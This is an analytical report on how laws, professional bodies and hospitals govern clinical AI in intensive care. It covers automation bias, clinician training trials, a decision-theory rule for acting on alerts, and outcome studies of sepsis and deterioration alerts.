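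The FDA justifies its position partly by stating that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the FDA cites only a 2004 paper to support this. The objection is fair, and newer results, such as those of Rosbach and colleagues, are mixed. But the FDA's simpler argument, that people in a hurry cannot properly review the basis for a recommendation, doesn't depend on that paper.

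The guidance barely addresses language models. It mentions AI as one method a developer might use, but Covington notes that it doesn't explain how the FDA will regulate chatbots for clinicians. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, a policy paper from November 2024, treated general tools such as ChatGPT as falling well outside the definition of a regulated device. A doctor could therefore get a norepinephrine dose from a general chatbot that no regulator had reviewed for that purpose, while a specialised tool giving the same advice would need authorisation.

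### Section 1557 and discriminatory tools

American anti-discrimination law applies whether or not a tool is a medical device. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funding. Section 92.210 of a 2024 regulation (Federal Register, 2024) extends this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The term also covers tools that are not automated, such as triage flowcharts, according to Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. A severity score that a nurse adds up by hand could therefore count.

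Hospitals, doctors and other recipients of the funding must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring one of the protected traits, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find. The AMA supported the ban on discrimination but strongly opposed creating new liability for physicians.

The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, which could leave a gap. The duty clearly covers a sepsis model that includes the patient's age. It might not cover a model that uses pulse oximeter readings but not race, even though those readings are biased by skin colour. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a hospital that searched only for race variables would miss the bias.

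The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces Section 1557. It can investigate complaints, and a provider that refuses to comply can ultimately lose federal funding. Providers had to comply with section 92.210 by May 1, 2025. Shortly before that date, the American College of Radiology warned that changed policy priorities, a reorganisation of HHS and the removal of online guidance had made future enforcement less clear.

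Section 92.210 appears to remain in force. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports that a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* in October 2025. The ruling concerned gender identity, and HHS (2026) announced in June that the regulation's core protections remained in effect.

A more recent change may matter more for decision tools. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under which HHS will no longer use disparate impact, meaning a policy's unequal effect on different groups, to establish discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. Biased software usually harms patients without anyone intending it, so unequal effects are often the main evidence of discrimination. Section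 1557 borrows from Title VI, but it is unclear how far the new rule weakens section 92.210. Hospitals must still look for biased tools, but they may face less federal pressure to do so.

### California's new laws

From January 1, 2027, California's AB 1979 requires health facilities, clinics, doctors' offices and group practices to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed clinician's ability to use independent professional judgement when AI informs a patient's care. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that the law covers any AI system whose prediction, recommendation or analysis aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Sepsis alerts and treatment recommenders fit that description.

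Law firms describe the duty differently. Sheppard and Hunton describe a duty to make sure clinicians *can* use their own judgement, but Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes a duty to make sure they *do*. A hospital could meet the first duty by giving the doctor the authority and information to reject a recommendation. The second might also require the hospital to check that the doctor had considered whether to reject it.

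AB 1979 sets no minimum for that review, such as a certain number of minutes, a written reason or a second opinion. A hospital could therefore have a policy that doctors are free to disagree with the software, yet staff the unit so thinly that they rarely have time to. Licensing boards and courts would have to decide whether such a policy counts as "reasonable steps".

The law prohibits a practice from letting AI independently perform clinical work that requires a licence, or using AI to direct unlicensed staff in that work. Scheduling software is exempt, as are documentation and communication tools that involve no professional judgement. A language model that summarises charts may or may not be exempt, because leaving out a history of heart failure as unimportant is arguably a clinical judgement.

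The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over violations by physicians. Licensing boards can also seek a court order when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. A court order is better suited to a clinic that lets software prescribe by itself than to a hospital that pressures its doctors to agree with the software.

A second bill, AB 2575, would have dealt with that pressure more directly. Holland & Knight report that it would have banned retaliation against workers for relying on a tool or declining to, and limited one way for vendors to shift liability to clinicians. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he considered its standard of proof impractical and thought the state labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. California's doctors will therefore have a law meant to protect their independent judgement, but not AB 2575's specific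 protection against retaliation.

SB 503, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, deals with bias. Developers and deployers, including health care providers, must make reasonable efforts to identify systems with foreseeable risks of worse access, care or outcomes for protected groups, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Developers must give deployers documentation on training data, performance and bias testing, and deployers must monitor the system's effects. SB 503 covers a tool's effects as well as its inputs, so it is better suited to the oximeter problem than section 92.210. It also places duties on the developer, who knows most about the training data.

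### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. A hospital is normally the deployer of the software it buys. AI that is itself a medical device counts as high risk if an independent body must assess it before sale, which is usual for software that guides treatment.

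Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Like AB 1979, the article sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation.

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Naming the doctor on duty as the overseer would not be enough if nobody had trained him or if his seniors expected him to accept whatever the software recommended. When the hospital controls the input data, it must also make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Giving the recommender blood pressure readings that are twenty minutes old could breach that duty.

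The hospital must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A patient's lawyers could use those logs to see what the software had recommended. But patients often take much longer than six months to bring a claim, so a hospital that wants to be able to explain its decisions should keep the logs longer.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, entered into force on July 27 and postponed the high-risk duties. They will now begin on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and on December 2, 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage. Systems already on the market when the duties begin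 will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

Breaching Article 26, or a provider's duties for high-risk systems, can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Each member state decides to what extent it will fine public authorities, so public and private hospitals could face different penalties for the same breach.

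Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2, 2025, and covers more than high-risk systems. Its original wording requires providers and deployers to do their best to give staff a sufficient understanding of AI, taking account of what staff already know and the patients affected. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would instead have required governments to encourage AI literacy. A hospital should therefore check the amended article before relying on the original wording. Article 26 separately requires trained people to oversee high-risk systems.

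### What professional bodies expect of doctors

Professional standards apply to the doctor personally. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* (2024) tells doctors to prescribe only when they know enough about the patient's health and are satisfied that the treatment meets the patient's needs. It makes no exception for treatments that software recommends. A doctor who ordered norepinephrine on software's advice without examining the patient could therefore breach the standard even if the advice was sound. The Council can begin proceedings, usually after serious or repeated failures, and the proceedings can end in restrictions on the doctor's practice or removal from the register.

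In the United States, each state's medical board licenses and disciplines doctors under state law. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) advises the boards but cannot bind them. Its 2024 guidance on AI holds doctors accountable for how they use AI, and treats failing to apply human judgement to AI output as a breach of professional duty. A state board could adopt that position when deciding a case, but the guidance alone doesn't give the board new powers.

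The FSMB began work on further recommendations in October 2026. KFF reports that its working group is concentrating on systems that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct physician supervision. The final recommendations will not be binding either, though boards and legislators may use them. The older principle that the physician is accountable does not make clear enough which physician that is if a system can prescribe without a doctor's approval.

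The AMA's October framework for agentic AI sets out four questions about a system that performs clinical work. Kallur summarises them as (1) what the AI does, (2) what evidence supports it and what happens if it fails, (3) what it may do and under whose oversight, and (4) who is responsible for the results. The AMA wants the second and third questions reviewed repeatedly, because a system should gain authority through evidence and keep it only while it performs well.

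Under the framework, the recommender would have little authority in the septic-shock case. The tool proposes a drug that can cause serious harm, and the evidence for tools like it comes from past records, so it should not start norepinephrine on its own. If the hospital later ran a randomised trial and patients did better with the tool, the framework could justify giving it more authority. A software update or a change in the unit's patients would be a reason to reconsider how much authority it has.

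The AMA and the FSMB differ most in emphasis. The FSMB starts from the individual doctor's duty to judge what the software recommends, while the AMA divides accountability among everyone with authority, control or knowledge of the risks. The two positions are compatible if doctors are responsible for judging what they can check and accountability for the rest is divided as the AMA proposes.

On November 12, the American Medical Association and the Federation of State Medical Boards published the proceedings of a joint forum. Their announcement, which cfelixcpa (2026) posted on NewsBreak as *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI*, lists modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce as priorities. The proceedings do not change a doctor's legal duties. State boards can already discipline a doctor for careless use of AI, but they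 generally have no authority over the company that built the software.

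## What a clinician needs to understand, and whether training works

The AI Act requires trained overseers, and professional rules prohibit careless use of AI, but neither sets out what the doctor in the septic-shock case should know about the recommender he is using. A workable standard is technical fluency, which means understanding a tool well enough to judge when its output should change a decision, but not necessarily well enough to build it.

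### Eight questions about a tool

Clinicians can learn what to ask about these tools from their known failures. The first Epic sepsis model often raised its score because a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, so clinicians need to know what a tool actually predicts. An oximeter that reads too high in patients with darker skin can lower a risk score, so clinicians also need to know which patients a tool works less well for. The table lists a question for each kind of failure, with invented answers for a unit that uses both a sepsis alert and a treatment recommender.

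| Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developers build it to predict or recommend? | "It recommends the fluid and vasopressor doses that it links to survival at 90 days. It ignores disability." | "It optimises sepsis care." |
| In which patients? | "Adults with sepsis in American intensive care units. Nobody has tested it on transplant patients, and we have many." | "They trained it on a huge database." |
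| How often are its alerts right here? | "Last quarter, about 15 in 100 flagged patients had sepsis, and the alert missed 4 cases in 10." | "Its area under the curve is 0.90." |
| Are its risks calibrated here? | "No. Of our patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent, about 20 percent died." | "Yes, it gives a percentage." |
| Which inputs may be missing or wrong? | "Blood pressure can arrive 20 minutes late, and fluid from the ambulance is often missing." | "It uses the whole electronic record." |
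| Does evidence show that acting on it helps patients? | "Not yet. The evidence comes from past records, and no trial has tested it." | "Patients whose treatment matched its advice were more likely to survive." |
| For whom does it perform worse? | "Probably patients with darker skin, because it relies on oximeter readings. We are checking those against blood samples." | "Nobody. Race isn't one of its inputs." |
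| What changed in the last update? | "The developer retrained it in March. Scores rose, so we tested a higher threshold before switching." | "We have the latest version." |

Several of the inadequate answers could be true, but they don't help the clinician decide. An adequate answer gives the clinician something to do differently, such as checking the monitor or taking an arterial sample. "Nobody has measured that" can also be adequate, because it is a reason to give the output less weight.

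An answer to the question about evidence can include impressive numbers and still be weak. Hadweh and colleagues describe a study of the sepsis alert TREWS across more than 590,000 hospital visits. Deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. An adequate answer would include the caveat that this difference may overstate the benefit of a quick response, because clinicians chose which alerts to act on. They may have responded faster to patients with obvious, treatable infections, or on shifts with enough staff.

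Doctors need to ask slightly different questions about language models, because these models have no alert threshold and their answers depend on what the user typed. Doctors should know which parts of the chart the model received, whether they revealed their own plan when asking for a second opinion, and whether the vendor can replace the model without telling staff.

### What clinicians can leave to others

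None of the eight answers requires programming, or any mathematics beyond proportions. A doctor doesn't need to derive the formula that reinforcement learning uses to value a patient's state, or explain how training adjusts a model's weights. Neither skill would help a doctor notice that tonight's blood pressure readings are late. A clinician interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said, "I do not need to understand the code behind an algorithm," but did want to know what data the developers had used and what the tool could not do.

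A doctor on shift can't produce all eight answers alone, so the hospital has to divide the work.

| | Bedside clinician | Unit's clinical lead | Hospital's technical team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Compares the inputs on the screen with the monitor and the patient | Decides when staff should stop using the tool | Measures delays and gaps in the data feed |
| Alerts and risks | Knows roughly how many alerts are false, and whether a score is a probability | Chooses the threshold, given the unit's staffing | Counts true alerts, false alerts and missed cases, and checks calibration |
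| Evidence | Knows whether a trial has shown a benefit | Reads the studies and sets the tool's permitted uses | Checks whether local patients resemble those in the studies |
| Patient groups | Knows which patients need an extra check | Decides what that check should be | Compares performance between groups |
| Updates | Knows what to do differently | Approves the new version | Tests it on recent patients first |

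The bedside clinician may be a nurse adjusting a norepinephrine infusion at three in the morning, when nobody from the technical team is available. Bedside staff therefore need the answers in advance, in a form they can read in a minute. If the technical team discovers late readings and tells only the clinical lead, the next patient is no safer. A small hospital with nobody who can do the technical work could ask a larger hospital or a university to do the testing. If it cannot get the answers from anyone, it has a good reason to leave the tool switched off.

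### How deep the understanding should go

People who agree on the questions can still disagree about how much a clinician must know to use the answers. One view is that clinicians should understand an AI tool the way they understand a laboratory test. Doctors use lactate results every day without knowing the chemistry of the analyser, but they know what raises the result, what can spoil the sample and how worried to be at a given level. The best argument for this view is that it requires a kind of knowledge intensive care staff already have, so a hospital could realistically expect it of everyone.

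The main weakness of comparing AI outputs to laboratory results is that laboratory results are more stable. A lactate level means much the same in any hospital, but the meaning of a sepsis score varies from one hospital to another. Some AI tools also recommend a drug dose, which a lactate result does not.

Others want clinicians to know more about how developers design models. In *A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* (2026), most of the experts consulted stressed AI foundations, and some wanted medical staff to have data analysis skills. The best argument for this view is that a list of questions covers only known failures. A doctor who knew that developers had split patients' records into four-hour windows might suspect a timing error without being warned about it.

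But knowing more about a model may not help clinicians much in making decisions. When Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians a biased model's predictions, the clinicians' accuracy was 61.7 percent without explanations and 63.9 percent with them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the difference was not statistically significant. This evidence is indirect, since reading an explanation is not the same as studying model design.

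Studying model design would also take time from clinical training, which helps clinicians notice when advice doesn't fit the patient. Even clinical skill takes years to develop enough to offer much protection against wrong advice. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions cut moderately experienced radiologists' accuracy from 81 to 25 percent, almost as low as beginners' accuracy.

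Supporters of institutional vetting want the hospital to test each tool and let clinicians rely on the result, much as they rely on the hospital pharmacy. Their best argument is that a hospital sees many more alerts than any one doctor. After 50 alerts, a doctor could not reliably distinguish a tool that is right 20 percent of the time from one that is right 30 percent, because the expected numbers of correct alerts are 10 and 15, and chance could easily produce a difference of five. A hospital with thousands of alerts could tell the two tools apart.

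Vetting measures only a model's average performance, and a hospital may not do it at all. The best-known independent test of the first Epic model appeared three years after the model's release. Even a thorough test on last year's patients cannot show that tonight's blood pressure reading is out of date.

For most tools, hospital vetting works well alongside the kind of fluency clinicians have with laboratory tests, because the hospital can measure average performance and the clinician can check the individual patient. Deeper knowledge is most useful to the clinical lead, who has time to apply it. When a tool recommends treatments, however, the bedside doctor also needs to understand why past records can make a treatment look better or worse than it is, because testing how well the tool predicts outcomes would not reveal that problem.

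### How experts have drawn up competency lists

Published lists of what clinicians should know mostly record what experts agree on. Several come from Delphi studies, in which a panel rates statements over several rounds until its members' views settle. *Artificial intelligence in medical education curriculum* (2022) describes one such list, for medical students. Participants submitted 220 suggestions, which the researchers merged into 41 items and then cut to 27 after consulting a medical academic and a computer scientist. The panel agreed strongly on 23. The first item, using health data in line with legal and ethical norms, is important but would not help a clinician spot a wrong dose.

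*A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students* (2026) is based on two rounds of ratings by 32 experts from universities, hospitals, research institutions and AI companies. An item stayed on the list only if its average importance rating was at least 4 out of 5 and the ratings did not vary widely. All 32 answered both rounds, so the agreement is well documented. But 30 held senior professional titles, and they may not have known what junior staff find hardest about using AI on a busy shift.

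Other lists start from published research. *Considering Clinician Competencies for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Tools* (Garvey, Thomas Craig and colleagues, 2022) reviews the literature on the competencies clinicians need. The *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (2026), for bedside nurses, combines a literature review with a preliminary evaluation by experts. Its components include understanding AI's limitations. One study it reviews found that 94.3 percent of nurses in an Iranian hospital sample had received no AI training, though the figure doesn't represent nurses worldwide.

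Henry (2025), in *Boost health AI training across medical education continuum*, reports that American Medical Association delegates voted to develop model learning objectives and teaching materials on AI, and to support courses for practising doctors. The vote isn't evidence about which lessons make patients safer.

In critical care, experts have aimed more of their recommendations at the people who introduce and evaluate AI. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (Cecconi, Greco and colleagues, 2025) presents the consensus of 22 experts, including Komorowski and Celi from the AI Clinician project. The panel was concerned with equity, transparency and the relationship between patients and clinicians. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) uses a multinational consensus to set out how to assess generative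 AI. The framework is more useful for choosing a language model than for judging one of the model's answers.

*Integration, challenges, and future of artificial intelligence in critical care medicine* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a narrative review that calls for AI literacy in clinical training and for shared governance. It did not formally assess the risk of bias in the studies it included.

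The lists differ in technical depth, from safe use at the bedside to data analysis and helping to develop new tools. They are also more general than the eight questions. A nurse could understand AI's limitations in general without knowing that five out of six alerts on her own unit are false. Agreement among experts, however carefully measured, does not show that a clinician who meets a list's requirements makes better decisions.

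### Whether training changes decisions

Many studies of AI education measure how much people think they have learned. *Perceptions and knowledge of machine learning for paediatric related decision support* surveyed clinical leaders in emergency care in the UK and Ireland, who rated their own knowledge higher after a short video. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, followed 372 medical students through a year of supervised work with diagnostic AI. Those who participated more reported larger gains in AI literacy and critical thinking. Neither study measured whether participants made better decisions.

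People's self-reports can be a poor guide to their behavior. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with 68 participants, mostly nurses, people gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings on average but still accepted half of them.

*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with confidence. In a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues, 111 medical students answered 25 exam questions with no AI, with reliable AI explanations or with convincing but false ones. The reliable explanations did not improve accuracy, and the false ones lowered it. Students who saw the false explanations tended to be confident whether or not they were right.

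The most informative trial of doctors trained to use AI comes from Pakistan. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured automation bias in doctors who use ChatGPT. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

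*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the flawed set scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only three of the six recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, so the loss on those three cases was probably larger, about 28 points if both groups did equally well on the rest. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1 percent with the flawed set.

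Twenty hours of training therefore did not stop wrong advice from misleading these doctors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect of that advice.

In a related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers trained about 60 doctors and then randomised which of them could use GPT-4o. LUMS, the Lahore university where the lead researcher works, reports scores of 71 percent with the model and 43 percent with conventional resources. That is a large benefit from having the model, but because every doctor had taken the training, this trial also doesn't show whether the training helped.

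Shorter teaching has produced mixed results. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but could not reliably tell whether the change was for the better. All the students had the lecture, so its effect is unknown.

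*To Err Is AI!* (2024) comes closer to testing training, although it concerns decision making with AI in general, not in medicine. Users practised finding faults in an AI system with the help of explanations, so that they might learn when to rely on it. The exercise did not improve their estimates of the system's performance or help them rely on it more appropriately.

Alsolamy, Aldirawi and Che Hassan (2026) are much more optimistic. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Education on Nursing Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units*, they conclude that AI education helps intensive care nurses decide faster and more accurately, but their evidence doesn't support such a firm conclusion. They call the paper a systematic review in its subtitle, but their method was a narrative synthesis, and only three of the 34 publications were original empirical studies. One of those three used AI in virtual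 reality to teach communication between professions, not to teach nurses about AI. Alsolamy and colleagues acknowledge that original studies are scarce.

Another 2026 study of intensive care nurses, *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, examined missed nursing care, which is care that patients needed but did not receive. After adjustment for other factors, nurses' training and support were not significantly associated with missed care. The study was observational, so it cannot rule out a benefit from training or support.

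There is better evidence for changing what doctors see on the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

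The size of the benefit is uncertain and may be smaller in practice. Other models can probably catch a planted error more easily than one they would all make, which could get a green light. Every doctor in the trial had AI training, so the trial also cannot show whether the display would work for doctors without that training.

Nobody has shown that training prevents clinicians from relying on harmful AI advice. A trial could test this by randomly assigning intensive care staff to training or no training, then giving both groups a mixture of good and bad AI recommendations. It would need to count how often staff rejected good advice as well as how often they accepted bad advice, because otherwise a course that taught them to distrust all AI advice would look like a success.

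*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) suggests what such a course could include. Clinicians would assess the patient before seeing the advice, practise in simulations with deliberately wrong recommendations, and pause when a recommendation conflicts with bedside findings. Everett and colleagues' trial gives little support for assessing the patient first. Practising with wrong recommendations seems more promising because clinicians rehearse the decision they find hard, but it could teach them to expect far more errors than a real tool makes.

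## When and how to rely on AI tools in the intensive care unit

Nobody has shown that training reliably protects clinicians from bad AI advice, so an intensive care unit also has to limit the harm such advice can do. Staff need to know how far to rely on each tool for each kind of action. That depends on the evidence for the tool, the harm a wrong action would do, whether they could reverse the action, and how long they have to check.

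### When an output justifies an action

A standard rule from decision theory links the evidence to the possible harm. Acting is worthwhile when

p > H ÷ (H + B)

Here p is the probability that the action is right for this patient, B is the benefit if it is right, and H is the harm if it is wrong.

Suppose 12 percent of a sepsis tool's alerts are correct. If finding a case early does 20 times as much good as an unnecessary bedside visit does harm, a visit is justified whenever the chance that the alert is correct is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 percent. A nurse should therefore check the patient. If unnecessary antibiotics do a quarter as much harm as prompt antibiotics do good, that chance has to be above 20 percent before giving them is justified, so the alert alone is not enough reason to start them.

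The weights are value judgements, and two sensible doctors could choose different ones. Treatment recommenders pose a worse problem, because nobody has measured p. The doctor in the septic-shock case cannot look up how often an early norepinephrine recommendation is right, so he has to estimate p from clinical evidence that doesn't depend on the software.

How much staff should check an AI tool's output before acting on it depends partly on whether they can undo the action and how much time they have. If they can undo it quickly, they can start, watch the patient and stop if she gets worse. If they can't undo it, they should find more time to check or decide without the tool.

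| Use | Evidence | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Time to check | Reasonable reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alert | Randomised trials of some systems, mainly outside intensive care | A wasted visit, or a missed patient if staff trust the absence of an alert | Yes, for a visit | Minutes | Go and look, but never take silence as reassurance |
| Vasopressor recommendation | Past records | Heart rhythm problems or tissue damage, or shock that lasts longer | The infusion is, the damage may not be | A few minutes | Treat it as one opinion, and act only with clinical reasons |
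| Automated ventilation | Varies by system | Too little oxygen, or lung injury | The settings are, lung injury may not be | None before each adjustment | Let it work within set limits, with alarms and someone ready to take over |
| Death prediction used to withdraw treatment | Accuracy studies that earlier withdrawals may distort | The death of someone who could have lived | No | Usually hours or days | Never use it as the sole reason |

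### Levels of automation

Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, asked how much of intensive care people would hand over to AI. They observed clinicians at work to identify six core tasks, surveyed 19 data scientists in three rounds, and interviewed 25 doctors and 36 nurses. The two groups largely agreed on four levels.

| Level | Division of work | Tasks placed there |
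|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI gives no significant help | Interacting with patients |
| 2 | AI helps, but a person is always needed | Diagnosis, prescribing treatment |
| 3 | AI could work alone, but people make it more reliable | Documentation, analysing medical data |
| 4 | AI works without human input, and people step in when it fails | Monitoring patient data |

The study records opinions. It reports 19 participants and no dropouts, but one data scientist counts as 9.1 percent of the answers on levels, which implies about 11 answers. If so, the 72.7 percent who wanted fully automated monitoring were eight people.

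The clinicians wanted either very reliable AI monitoring or none. One nurse explained that staff still had to watch the patient as well as the AI, which left less time for care. But the clinicians wanted to keep the final decision on treatment, and one doctor thought it would be "too dangerous" for a system to start a therapy directly.

Bienefeld and colleagues drew up a decision rule from these answers and earlier research. They recommend level 4 if the AI is almost perfectly reliable and raises no ethical or social concerns. If the AI is less reliable, level 2 or 3 is suitable as long as clinicians can interpret its output or someone else is accountable for the result. If it is neither reliable nor interpretable and clinicians remain accountable, the unit should stay at level 1 or not use the AI.

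Linking accountability to control in this way is fair to clinicians, but it doesn't necessarily protect patients. An unreliable recommender would be just as likely to suggest a harmful dose if its developer were liable. The rule also doesn't separately consider whether a decision can be reversed. An error rate that is acceptable in a chart summary, which a doctor can correct, would be unacceptable in a decision to turn off a ventilator.

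### What the outcome studies of alerts found

None of the sepsis alerts discussed so far is nearly reliable enough for level 4. An imperfect alert can still save lives if it brings help sooner, but testing whether it does requires comparing patients' outcomes with and without the alert.

The 2022 study of the sepsis alert TREWS linked quick responses to the alert with fewer deaths. It could not compare patients with and without alerts, because TREWS had flagged all 6,877 patients with sepsis in the main analysis before they received antibiotics.

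On April 30, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a commercial sepsis alert based on TREWS, which means it found the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's summary (2026) contains accuracy results but no data on deaths. HealthDay (2026), however, reported that the agency had approved a tool that had reduced deaths by nearly 20 percent, a figure it attributed to Johns Hopkins University, where researchers developed TREWS. That figure is close to the relative difference of about 19 percent in the 2022 study.

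The accuracy study covered 7,732 hospital visits at four hospitals, and doctors decided which of the possible cases were sepsis. The device flagged 185 of the 233 sepsis cases within the permitted time, or 79.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 74.2 to 84.6 percent). It missed the study's target, which was a lower confidence bound above 80 percent, but the agency accepted the evidence as a whole. Specificity was 89.5 percent. Of 1,895 flags, 221 were correct, or 11.7 percent, in a population where about 3 percent had sepsis.

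A flag could count as correct even if it came up to 24 hours after sepsis began, so the results don't show how much warning staff would get. The device's 115 inputs also include medications and consultation orders, so some flags may partly reflect a clinician's existing suspicion, as the first Epic model's did. HealthDay reports that clearance makes federal reimbursement possible, which could encourage hospitals to buy the device before a randomised trial has measured its effect on deaths.

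The Epic Deterioration Index is broader than a sepsis alert. According to The Hospitalist, it uses 31 measures to predict whether a patient will need a rapid response team (staff who come urgently to a deteriorating patient), move to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced that in a *NEJM AI* study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of its hospitals, the death rate fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent with the warning system. If the system caused the whole difference, it prevented one death for every 22 high-risk patients.

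A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that an AI tool saved lives. Staffing, treatments and the mix of patients can all change over the same period, and so can the group labelled "high-risk". If 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die, and the next year's group also includes 242 milder cases who all survive, the death rate falls from 23.1 to 18.6 percent even though the tool saved no one. A hospital that reports such a fall should check whether staff were recording more measurements or an update had shifted the tool's scores.

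An earlier study at Stanford used a stronger design, called regression discontinuity, which compares outcomes just above and just below a cut-off. A score of 65 out of 100 triggered the alert, so patients who scored 64 and 66 were nearly alike except that only the second had an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that the alert programme was associated with significantly fewer escalations of care, and that measured patient characteristics did not change abruptly at the cut-off. The result applies best to patients who scored near 65, and it concerns a combined outcome, so it cannot confirm the drop in deaths in New Jersey.

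### Randomised trials, and why SCREEN is hard to read

Yaseen Arabi and colleagues tested electronic sepsis screening in SCREEN, a trial of 60,055 patients on general wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used qSOFA, a fixed rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state that a nurse could apply by hand. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the software notified nurses and the medical team and required them to acknowledge the alert.

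In SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial, all the wards began with the alert running but hidden. Groups of five wards then switched to visible alerts in a random order until every ward had them. Most of the comparison data therefore came from early in the trial and most of the alert data from later, when COVID-19 had changed who was in hospital. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports that 11.8 percent of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2 percent of the comparison group.

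The raw death rates were 3.2 percent with visible alerts and 3.1 percent without. After adjustment for time period and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15 percent lower with alerts (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 23 percent). By this estimate, about 3.7 percent of the alert group would have died without visible alerts. News coverage such as HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) led with the reduction. The reduction may well be real, because the design requires an adjustment for time, but the estimate depends on that adjustment being right during a pandemic.

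Some bad outcomes were also more common in the alert group. New kidney replacement therapy, usually dialysis, rose from 3.6 to 4.5 percent, and new infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, rose from 0.5 to 0.6 percent. Emergency calls for a suspected cardiac arrest rose from 0.6 to 1.0 percent, although *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* cautions that this may not mean more arrests. All three increases remained significant after adjustment. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4 percent received intravenous fluid within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8 percent when they could not. More treatment could explain some of the benefit and some of the harm.

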